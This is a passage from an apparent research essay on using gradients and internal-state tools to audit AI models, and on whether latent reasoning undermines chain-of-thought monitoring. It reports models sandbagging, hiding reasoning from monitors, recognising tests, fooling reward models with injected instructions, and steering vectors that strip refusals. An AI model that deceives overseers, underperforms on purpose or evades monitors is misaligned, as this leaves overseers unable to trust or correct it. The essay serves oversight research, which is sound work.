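The theorem assumes that the features vary continuously around $x$ and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under test with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess which of two local behaviours the model has. In the worst case over possible models, the rate of correct detections can't exceed the rate of false alarms.

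With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the baseline output. If three models each output 1 at both $x = 1$ and a baseline of $x = 0$, they all get an attribution of 0, even if their gradients at $x = 1$ are 1, 0 and −1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which the theorem doesn't cover, can always detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes. Integrated gradients also remains usable as an estimate of a patch's effect, because that effect depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints. The theorem limits only what an attribution can establish by itself, and someone who also knows that the model is linear, for instance, can learn a lot from one. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for input features, but the argument should carry over to latent states if the layers after them are flexible enough.

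Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived models. They trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in nearly all tests. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data but no better than guessing on images, so even a 10% change can be too large for a gradient to predict its effect.

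Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with altered inputs, which works if its output can't change too abruptly. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could test every combination of changes to a large latent state this way.

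All of this assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the overseer, but people can also deliberately make gradient explanations misleading.

### Choices that jump

When a model samples a token, a derivative computed with the text held fixed leaves out the state's effect on which text the model writes. Researchers can include this effect by differentiating the probability of an outcome instead of the outcome of one run. Suppose a model with internal state $h$ samples token A with probability $\sigma(h)$ and token B otherwise, then approves a loan 90% of the time after A and 20% after B. The overall probability of approval is $0.2 + 0.7\,\sigma(h)$, and its derivative at $h = 0$ is 0.175.

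Researchers don't need to know the 90% and the 20% to estimate this derivative. They can sample many texts and weight each outcome $R$ by how quickly the log-probability of its text changes with $h$:

$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\frac{d}{dh}\log p(\text{text})\right]$$

The estimate can be very noisy for long chains of reasoning. It also describes the model's average behaviour over possible runs, so it can't explain the particular run an overseer is investigating.

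A similar problem arises in models with many expert subnetworks, where a router scores the experts for each token and uses only the top few. Suppose the router uses only the top expert, and it scores one expert 0.51 and another 0.49. The first would output 3 and the second 10. The derivative shows how the first expert's output responds to a small change, but not that a slightly larger change would switch the router to the second expert and make the output jump to 10.

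The router's scores change smoothly, so researchers can estimate how close the router is to switching experts. If the gap between the scores is 0.02 and the gap's gradient has length 0.5, a change of about 0.04 in the most effective direction would close the gap. To find out what happens after the switch, researchers have to force the router to choose the other expert and run the model.

The number of reasoning steps also changes in jumps, since a model can't take 6.01 steps. If the model stops once a confidence score passes 0.9, raising the score from 0.899 to 0.901 removes all the later steps. A derivative that holds the number of steps fixed doesn't capture this change. Coconut avoids the problem by producing a fixed number of latent thoughts.

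### States that no input produces

Several of these remedies replace the derivative with a larger intervention, which can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) reports this effect for three common methods, including adding a difference in means. Even combining parts of two natural states, meaning states that real inputs produce, can have this effect. For example, if natural states fill a circle, taking the first coordinate from its rightmost point and the second from its highest point gives a point outside the circle.

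Leaving the natural range does no harm if the change doesn't affect later layers. But sometimes it activates a part of the network that is normally silent, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. Their toy network has three hidden units and outputs class A if any of them is active. Natural A states activate only the first or second unit, and natural B states activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B states to a B state makes the network output A. For one of the two B states, this works only through the third unit, which no natural state activates, even though the switch to A seems to confirm that this direction carries the class.

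Infinitesimal changes mostly avoid this problem, because the network stays in its natural state while the software computes the derivative. In the toy example, the third unit stays off until the researcher has added two thirds of the difference, so the derivative at that B state is zero. But the natural A states lie exactly at the third unit's threshold, where even the smallest push in some directions turns it on.

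A derivative can also measure the effect of a change in a direction in which natural states never vary. Suppose two coordinates are always equal in real use, and $y = h_1 + 100(h_1 - h_2)$. The gradient is $(101, -100)$, which makes both coordinates look very influential. But when both increase by one unit, the output increases by only 1. Restricting the gradient to directions of natural variation gives a more useful answer, but could miss a rare input that makes the two coordinates differ.

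An altered state may also look harmless in one context and be harmful in another. In an extended version of the toy network, one altered state still leads to A until a separate context signal passes 0.75, then to a third class, C. Natural states do not lead to C until the signal passes 1. Checking every possible context is infeasible.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues trained interventions to stay close to natural states. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. They caution that this doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. Their examples of harm come from constructed networks, so the examples don't show how common such harm is in language models.

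### Influence and meaning

Suppose a loan score has a derivative of 5 along a direction that separates applicants by address. If address and income are correlated in the examples used to find the direction, the direction could represent either one, and the derivative would be 5 in both cases. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart an equivalence class. Measuring the derivative precisely doesn't narrow the class if every explanation in it predicts the same number. To distinguish address from income, the researcher needs applicants for whom the two aren't correlated.

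A more demanding test is whether later computation treats a state as what it supposedly represents. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained seven-billion-parameter language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed a model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the altered bit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When they replaced the next move with a different one, the result changed accordingly.

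Steering can succeed without passing such a test. Shih and colleagues also tried function vectors, a common kind of steering vector. In the first version of the task, one of these produced the target answer in 64% of new examples, but only about 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the bit. The effective vectors for changing verbs to the past tense were 77 times as long as the typical natural change, and those for translating English into Spanish were 26 times as long. Vectors of natural size had little effect, so steering could produce the right answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well, so their results don't show how often this happens.

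Researchers can compare derivatives across contexts to help test what a state means. Suppose $y = ms + b$, where $s$ is the stored state, $m$ is 1 or −1 depending on the next move, and $b$ is a bias. When $m = 1$, the derivatives with respect to $s$ and $b$ are both 1, so they don't distinguish the roles of $s$ and $b$. When $m = -1$, the derivative with respect to $s$ becomes −1, while the one with respect to $b$ remains 1. This comparison works because the researcher knows how the next move should affect the answer. Researchers rarely have such a precise rule for states labelled "honesty" or "deception".

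## Using derivatives to inspect and probe a model

Despite these limits, derivatives can help an overseer work out what a trained model might do. They can narrow down which internal states to test, find internal changes that bring out behaviour the model doesn't show on ordinary prompts, and supply a signal for changing what a state represents.

### Choosing which states to test

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of 10,000 components led a model to reject a loan application. Patching each one separately takes 10,000 forward passes for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all 10,000 patches with two forward passes and one backward pass. If the auditor then patches only the 100 components with the largest estimated effects, the total is 103 passes, about 1% as many.

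Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, tested a related screen. They attached a sparse autoencoder to language models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active. They used gradients to score all the features at once, then removed the highest-scoring ones while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Removing 50 to 100 of these did much more damage than removing the same number of the most active features, the most frequently active features or random features. These are fairly weak baselines, since none of them uses a gradient.

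The auditor never tests the other 9,900 components. A screen can miss saturated states, dormant backups and triggers that the prompt doesn't set off, and a concealed behaviour may depend on these. Testing low-ranked components at random helps only if many of them matter. If 1% of the 9,900 matter, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only five matter, the chance is about 14%. Patching random groups, as Kramár and colleagues do, covers more components per run, but opposing effects within a group can cancel. So a screen can find important components quickly, but it gives little assurance that there are no others.

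### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditor can also use gradients to find internal states that no prompt in the test set produces. Searching over prompts this way is harder, because an internal vector can change by any small amount but the step that turns text into tokens isn't differentiable, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out.

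Deep causal transcoding, a method from late 2024, searches for influential vectors without specifying a behaviour in advance. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the average change in the state at layer 20 when a researcher adds the vector $\theta$ at layer 10. The method approximates this function with a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,\sigma(v_i\cdot\theta)\,u_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction to add at layer 10, $u_i$ is the change it causes at layer 20, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the effect. If the function $\sigma$ is linear, a singular value decomposition of the Jacobian gives the directions. This recovers the separate directions only if they are perpendicular, which is unlikely in a model with more features than dimensions. A version with an exponential $\sigma$ computes gradients after adding a vector of a chosen length, so it also accounts for curvature. The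 method searches for vectors that cause large changes and penalizes them for resembling one another. Finding 512 vectors in ten rounds takes 5,120 backward passes per prompt, compared with 4,096 for a full Jacobian of the same model.

On harmful requests, the exponential version found directions that weakened a model's refusals more than those found by the linear version, regardless of the number of training prompts. Another test used a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that its developers had trained to answer such requests with gibberish. A vector found from eight requests made the model give harmful answers to 62% of test requests. The developers had reported a 6.2% success rate for a different attack on the model's internal states.

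The most relevant test for auditing used a mathematics model that researchers had trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contained a password. It solved 3% of problems without the password and 65% with it. Adding one of the vectors raised the score without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap. But the researcher chose this vector by testing all 512 on 32 problems with known answers. An auditor who didn't know what kind of behaviour to look for would have to examine the effects of all 512.

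Latent adversarial training uses a similar search to make a model safer. With $w$ for the weights, $h$ for a hidden state and $L$ for a loss that is high when the model behaves badly, it solves

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L(w,\,h+\delta)$$

Training first uses gradients to find, for each example, the small change $\delta$ that makes the model behave worst. It then updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) chooses each $\delta$ to bring out a particular unwanted behaviour. It reports that this removes such behaviours more thoroughly than existing training methods alone, with little or no loss of performance in typical use.

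Training against some directions may not affect others. In a Qwen model, about 240 of the 512 vectors from deep causal transcoding seemed to weaken refusals, and they didn't all lie close to a single direction. A model that passes a test using one search method can therefore fail a test using another.

A more basic objection is that the model may never show the behaviour without the artificial state. This is a bigger problem for conclusions about a model's tendencies than for conclusions about its abilities. A vector of a few thousand numbers can't contain the solutions to problems that weren't used to choose it, so the mathematics result is good evidence that the ability was already in the model. But if a vector makes a model say that it wants to deceive its users, the vector may have created that tendency.

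*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. One tool added a vector meant to make the models more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. This vector came from a difference in means rather than a gradient, but a vector found by gradient search could mislead an auditor in the same way. It is best to treat such a result as a lead and confirm it by finding a real prompt that produces the behaviour.

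### Reading a state and correcting it

A neural network that can answer questions about a model's internal state can also provide a loss for changing that state, based on its answers. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as a decoder that answers such questions. For one training example, they told the original model to imagine it was a pirate and asked it the colour of the sky. The decoder received the original model's states from a middle layer and learned to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". In some examples, the researchers withheld the states at the instruction so the decoder couldn't just copy its words.

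The decoder beat GPT-4 by 10.8 percentage points at uncovering hidden instructions. The decoder was given only the model's internal states from the user's message, whereas GPT-4 was given both the message and the model's reply.

To correct the model, a researcher writes a question and the desired answer, such as "Is the model biased?" and "No". The loss is low when the decoder gives that answer:

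$$L(h) = -\log p_{\text{decoder}}(\text{answer}\mid h,\text{question})$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial h$ shows how to change the state to make the answer more likely. The chain rule then extends it to the original model's weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

Pan and colleagues updated the weights this way, which let them describe a correction in ordinary language instead of collecting examples of the desired output. Of the methods they compared, only theirs significantly reduced the effect of stereotypes on the probabilities the model gives to sentences. They also used the method to bring out harmful knowledge in models trained to withhold it.

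Later decoders, called activation oracles, learn from more varied questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests them on four auditing tasks, including describing what fine-tuning has taught a model, even though their training included no states from fine-tuned models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives the oracle states from several layers and positions at once. It also warns that an oracle can score well by reconstructing the text around a state and answering from that, in which case the overseer could just as well have read the text. An oracle is also a neural network, so its answers can supply a loss just as the original decoder's can.

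A description of a state may still leave out what influenced the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested two of the systems that describe states in sentences. Some prompts contained a hint about which answer to choose, such as another person's opinion. On survey questions, a simple classifier could predict the model's answer from the descriptions almost perfectly. It could barely detect whether the hint had changed that answer, scoring at most 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

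The states contained more information than the descriptions. On one set of questions, a linear probe on a single coordinate of the state scored 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions. Sood suggests that training never rewarded the system for mentioning whether the hint had worked. The evidence comes from two fairly small models and a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. An overseer could answer this particular question more simply by removing the hint and running the model again.

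Training a model against a decoder can hide a bad behaviour from the decoder without removing it. Suppose the behaviour depends on $h_1 + h_2$, but the decoder reads only $h_1$. If the state is $(1, 0)$, the decoder flags it. Training can prevent this by moving the state to $(0, 0)$, which ends the behaviour, or to $(0, 1)$, which preserves it. Both lower the decoder's loss equally, and if the rest of training rewards the behaviour, the second is more likely.

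Evidence on whether training against a decoder makes it less reliable is indirect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts, but the training changed the decoder rather than the model it reads. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to avoid confessing their hidden behaviours, then had an agent look for those behaviours. For models that had learned the behaviour from documents, tools that read or alter internal states raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With a stronger training method that also penalised confessions, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points. This training targeted what the models wrote, not their internal states, so using a decoder directly in training could reduce its reliability more. One precaution is to keep a second decoder out of training and use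 it only for checking, though two similar decoders may share blind spots.

### Tracing a feature to its training data

After finding a worrying feature, an overseer may want to know which training examples produced it. Influence functions estimate how a model's weights would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, apply them to a direction $v$ inside the model, such as one from a linear probe. If $a(x)$ is the state on a test prompt $x$, the estimated effect of a training example $z$ on the concept is

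$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_w\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L(z)$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_w L(z)$ estimates how the weights would change, and the remaining factor converts this into a change in the concept's activation.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. They removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained the model. This reduced the unwanted trait more than removing the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence functions, which start from a particular output instead of a concept.

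They also tried a much simpler filter, which takes the dot product of $v$ with the model's state on each training example and needs no gradients. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, while the gradient method took 1,170 seconds plus the time to compute $H^{-1}$. The filter worked well when the harmful examples resembled the test prompts but sometimes failed when they didn't, as with mistakes in arithmetic problems.

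On a real collection of conversations, the simple filter gave the best overall result. A model trained on the 5% of examples the filter rated safest scored the same for following instructions as one trained on the full dataset, and its harmfulness score was 0.8 rather than 2.3, though both are low on a scale that runs to 100. Gradients are therefore most useful when the harmful data doesn't look like the behaviour it causes, which is also when a person is least likely to spot the data.

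Yu and colleagues trace influence to individual features within a training example. If $g$ is the weight gradient from that example and $s$ is a fixed vector computed from the test question, the influence is essentially the single number $s\cdot g$. One backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every feature. In practice, this is 10 to 20 times faster than handling the features separately. To save more time, they first compare gradients and keep only the 1% to 10% of training examples most similar to the test question.

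For a question about why the constellation Orion seems to move, the top result was a training question about the Earth's rotation and the apparent movement of the stars. The match is plausible, but the removal tests show only that the chosen features matter when the model answers. Testing whether the training example taught the model those features would require retraining the model without that example.

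*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the effect of training examples through the Jacobian of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder sets negative values to zero, so a feature that is off has a derivative of zero. The method therefore ignores that feature and assigns no influence to an example that would have switched it on. *Under the Influence* (2026) proposes testing influence functions in general by planting a known property in some of the training data, confirming that the model learns it, and checking whether the method finds those examples.

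### Access to the weights

The gradient-based methods need a backward pass through the model, which only someone with the weights can run. For open-weight models, that is anyone with enough computing power. For other models, the company with the weights could run the backward pass itself and give an auditor only the gradients. Linear probes, the simple filter for training data, and decoders used only for reading need the model's internal states but not its gradients.

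Outside evaluators rarely get this much access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they can often only send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and that they usually have days rather than weeks to do their work. It proposes three levels of access, and only the highest includes internal states and gradients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and makes "deep, secure access to non-public information" part of its definition of an audit.

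Access can be limited even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't query the main model involved, so nobody outside the company could have computed its gradients.

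Some access to internal states seems to help. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies told by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Detectors trained on 100 transcripts and the states from one layer near the output scored 0.92 on average (0.5 is chance), while those trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal states scored 0.90. Adding more layers barely helped. However, detectors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. These tests measured the value of seeing a model's states, so they don't show whether gradients would add anything.

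### Comparison with simpler auditing tools

*AuditBench* offers the broadest comparison of auditing tools. An agent that could only chat with the target models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to the models' internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, for example by starting the target's reply for it.

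Tools that read internal states helped in particular cases. For a group of models that secretly opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. Useful evidence was also not always enough. In one case, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming tests, but the agent failed to work out that the model was writing answers that passed only the specific tests.

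Prompting's advantage may come partly from how readily the test models reveal their hidden behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model's outputs mention its planted bias and how often an auditor discovers that bias by prompting alone. Tools that inspect a model's internals could be more valuable for a model whose outputs never mentioned its hidden aim.

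None of the internal tools in *AuditBench* computes a gradient through the model under investigation, so the benchmark doesn't show whether gradients justify the extra access. The closest comparison is Anthropic's test of the Jacobian lens on six transcripts, but that test compared the lens with another internal tool, not with prompting. A fair test would give gradient-based tools to an auditor who can also prompt the model, and measure how many more hidden behaviours the auditor finds than without them.

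## Hidden continuous reasoning or readable text: the argument from differentiability

Gradients might also help with oversight before anyone inspects a model, by making it easier to train the model to behave well. This is one argument for latent reasoning models. Although vectors are much harder to read than text, they could still be better for alignment (getting a model to do what people want), because training can send gradients back through the reasoning itself.

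### Training on good answers without a grader

Developers improve today's reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This works well when a program can grade the attempts exactly, as with code that has to pass tests or proofs that software can check. But no program can check whether a joke is funny or advice is considerate, and the same is true of much of what people mean by good behaviour.

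People can grade such answers, but training produces too many for them to grade them all. Developers therefore usually collect human grades for a sample, train a second network (a reward model) to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The model being trained can then learn to get higher rewards than its answers deserve, for example by inserting instructions to the reward model into them.

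Supervised fine-tuning avoids this because it has no grader. Researchers collect good answers and train the model to give them a higher probability. But if the model is supposed to reason before it answers, the dataset is incomplete, because it contains questions and good answers but no reasoning. The model can write its own reasoning, but a backward pass from the answer can't improve the choice of tokens, because sampling isn't differentiable.

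A latent reasoning model doesn't have this problem. Let $x$ be the question, $y^*$ the good answer, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the latent thoughts and $\theta$ the weights. The loss is $L = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_K)$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{dL}{dz_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta}$$

The first term covers how the model turns its thoughts into an answer. Each term in the sum multiplies the weights' effect on one thought by that thought's total effect on the loss, including its effect through later thoughts. Backpropagation through time computes all of this in a single backward pass. The model learns to think in whatever way makes the good answers more likely, without a reward model.

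Agents that use tools would still need reinforcement learning, because their actions have effects outside the network. But gradients could pass through the reasoning between actions.

All of this concerns training, and a model trained this way is no easier to inspect.

### The recipe has already been tried on a small scale

Hao and colleagues tried nearly this recipe when they developed Coconut. In *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, Biddulph (2025) notes their finding that models trained only on questions and answers did no better than models that don't reason at all. Chen, Leong and colleagues later got the same result with six latent steps in GPT-2. Coconut and CODI did better because they also learned from written reasoning.

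This is a problem for the argument, which is most attractive for tasks where nobody has written the reasoning down. For example, people rarely explain how they came up with a joke. Written examples might be unnecessary for larger models, or with methods that keep gradients from vanishing or exploding along the chain, such as rescaling them at each step. But the published failures are evidence against the simple version of the argument.

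Biddulph thinks the dependence on written reasoning is good, because learning from human reasoning may discourage a model from developing completely alien ways of thinking. If that's right, it is a reason to keep text in training, but not an argument for gradients.

### What policy gradients can do for text

Text reasoning can learn from the same good answers, also without a reward model. Suppose the model writes some reasoning $c$, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the good answer, $R(c) = p_\theta(y^* \mid x, c)$. The average reward over everything the model might write is simply its overall probability of giving the good answer. The gradient of that average has two parts:

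$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_c[R(c)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\big[R(c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x)\big]}_{\text{which text the model writes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\nabla_\theta R(c)\big]}_{\text{how it uses the text}}$$

The first part is the policy gradient, which researchers estimate by sampling. It makes a piece of reasoning more likely in proportion to how well it worked. The second part is an ordinary derivative that holds the text fixed and passes through the latent states at every reasoning position.

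Text reasoning can be differentiated, except along the paths that pass through the choice of tokens. Policy gradients don't make it equivalent to continuous reasoning, because they only estimate the effect of those paths, whereas continuous reasoning allows an exact derivative.

The same division applies when an overseer differentiates with respect to a latent state instead of the weights. Take the loan model that writes token A with probability $\sigma(h)$ and token B otherwise, and approves 90% of the time after A and 20% after B. Suppose that $h$ also affects the decision directly, so that at $h = 0$ these approval rates rise by 0.02 and 0.04 per unit of $h$. The overall approval rate then changes at

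$$0.25 \times (0.9 - 0.2) + 0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.205$$

A backward pass with the text fixed gives 0.02 or 0.04, depending on which token the model wrote. It misses the other 0.175, which comes from the choice between tokens. The missing part is much larger in this example, though it needn't be in general.

### How much the sampling costs

To estimate the 0.175 by sampling, a researcher multiplies each run's reward by the derivative of the run's log-probability. With the approval rates as rewards, a run with A gives $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and a run with B gives $0.2 \times (-0.5) = -0.10$. These average to 0.175, but neither is close to it, and one has the wrong sign. If the researcher first subtracts the average reward of 0.55 from each reward, both runs give exactly 0.175. Developers do something similar when they compare several attempts at the same prompt.

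That trick works perfectly only because there is a single choice. Suppose instead that the reward is the sum of the effects of 1,001 such choices, made independently. The estimate for any one of them now includes random variation from the other 1,000, and its standard deviation is about 32 times the derivative. Reducing this to a tenth of the derivative would take about 100,000 samples. Training doesn't need that much accuracy for every choice, since errors partly average out over many prompts and updates, but this variation makes one reward for a long chain of reasoning a weak signal.

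Backpropagation through latent thoughts gives the exact gradient for a question in one pass. However, the model has to compute its thoughts one after another, and the software has to store or recompute the intermediate values for the whole chain. A model that reasons in text also has to write its tokens in sequence, but it can then process them all in parallel for the backward pass. Even if a gradient takes less compute, training doesn't necessarily need fewer good answers, because researchers can sample many chains of reasoning for the same answer.

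The argument for latent reasoning therefore rests on efficiency. If sampling takes too much compute, developers may fall back on reward models for tasks without exact grading, and latent reasoning would let them avoid that. This is plausible, but it assumes latent reasoning would save compute at a scale where it has not yet been shown to work.

Another way to train text reasoning avoids the sampling problem. A second model could take the good answer and generate reasoning that leads to it, and the first model could train on that reasoning. The danger is that a model given the answer will generate a justification for it, which is a different skill from working the answer out.

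### The decision to stop thinking

Latent reasoning still involves some discrete choices, even though gradients can pass through its vectors. A model that can reason longer about harder problems has to choose when to stop, whether it reasons in words or vectors.

One reply is to fix the number of thoughts, as Coconut does, which wastes computation on easy problems and limits the model on hard ones. Another is to have the model give a probability of stopping and train on the average loss. If it stops after three thoughts with probability $q$ and otherwise after six, and the losses are 1.2 and 0.4, the average loss is

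$$1.2\,q + 0.4\,(1 - q)$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is 0.8, so training makes early stopping less likely. However, the software has to compute both outcomes, and with many possible stopping points it has to run the chain to its maximum length every time. Developers could also use a policy gradient for the stopping decisions alone, which would involve far fewer sampled choices than using one for every word.

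### The same objective, but not necessarily a better model

Even if latent reasoning makes training on good answers efficient, the resulting model would not necessarily be better aligned than a text model trained on the same answers. Backpropagation through time, policy gradients and evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that help, can all optimize the same objective. Any advantage in alignment would have to come from differences in the solutions each method tends to find, and the argument includes no evidence about those differences.

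For example, one model might give considerate advice to everyone, while another does so only when a prompt resembles its training data. If both give the good answer on every training example, the loss can't distinguish them, even though we care about how they behave on other prompts.

Defenders of the recipe can reply that they claim only that avoiding a reward model removes a known way for training to go wrong, since the model has no grader to fool, and not that gradients instil better values. That seems right, but it applies equally to a text model whose reward is the probability of a known good answer. Companies would also probably use reinforcement learning afterwards to make the model a useful agent, which could bring the reward model back.

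Good outputs are also poor evidence of a sound process. Jin and colleagues' Coconut model became more accurate at graph-hopping, but when the problem was edited, its answers changed to match less often. Although gradients had passed through its latent thoughts throughout training, it had learned to get the answer some other way. This was a small model on one artificial task, but training on good answers can't rule out this kind of failure.

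### Why readable reasoning is valuable

A model's written reasoning lets an overseer see some of the process behind its output, as well as the output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for using this reasoning as a safety measure. Its roughly 40 authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It proposes automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that people can block the action or look more closely.

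They give two reasons why this might work, the first being that models have to write things down to solve hard problems. Within a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result computed near the top can't return to the bottom except as a written token. Any long enough sequence of steps must therefore pass through the text. If the most dangerous acts require long planning, at least part of that planning should be visible.

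The other reason is that models tend to reason openly even when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before hacking or sabotaging. Developers usually reward the outcome of the reasoning rather than its wording, so the text can contain intentions that the model would have learned to keep out of its answers.

Latent thoughts undermine the first reason because they pass a vector from the top of the network back to the bottom without writing any text. They also undermine the second, because a habit of reasoning openly doesn't help a monitor if the reasoning isn't in words.

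### Where written reasoning fails

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the chain of thought drift from ordinary language, and training the reasoning to look good could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Even training only the final answers might affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Some harmful acts may need little reasoning, so a harmless-looking chain of thought isn't strong evidence that a model is safe.

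There is already evidence that models leave information they used out of their written reasoning. NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* reports that a 2025 Anthropic paper found Claude mentioned hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. But copying an answer from a hint takes almost no reasoning, so these figures mostly measure whether models disclose what they could leave out, and are weak evidence about tasks where a model has to write down its reasoning to reach an answer.

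The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a similar gap. On 10 of 16 evaluations, Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test more than 5% of the time, while the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned one. It also reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found reasoning full of oddly used words such as "marinade" and "overshadow". In one case, a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones.

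That last case shows why incomplete reasoning can still be useful. The answer alone would have looked like an ordinary failure, but the text showed that the model could have answered correctly.

These weaknesses have led some people to wonder whether latent reasoning might be easier to oversee. *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, published on the personal website iter.ca, suggests that a model may find it harder to fake a latent thought, since there is no readable version to control. The notes add that a few vectors replace many words, which leaves fewer places to look. But putting more into each vector could make it harder to separate the ideas it contains, and the notes still lean towards the view that latent reasoning is worse for safety.

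The author also trained a model to answer questions about CODI's latent thoughts. Its interpretations were mostly coherent but wrong. When asked what CODI was thinking about, it answered "72", the final answer to the problem. All of its training tasks involved the final answer, so it probably learned to predict that and little else.

### Looped models and the reports about Astra

The dispute became less hypothetical in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The technique is called "recurrent depth",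 according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

Recurrent depth usually means running the same layers several times before producing each token. Unlike Coconut, a looped model can still write out its reasoning between loops, but it can do more work per token without writing anything. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes readable reasoning as a lucky side effect of a technique developers adopted to make models more capable. A more efficient technique could therefore displace it without anyone intending to reduce oversight.

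*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measures the effect in small open models. Each problem contained a factor that decided the answer, and the prompts pressed the model to conceal it. A monitor checked whether the written reasoning mentioned and used the factor. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran its layers eight times instead of four, its score on this check fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering.

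Other tasks showed weaker or different trends, and the looped models did not do substantially worse than ordinary models of the same size or depth. More loops can reduce what a given model writes down, but the looped design alone doesn't make a model unreadable. The results come from much smaller models than Astra, so they aren't enough to determine how worried people should be about Astra.

### Decoding latent arithmetic

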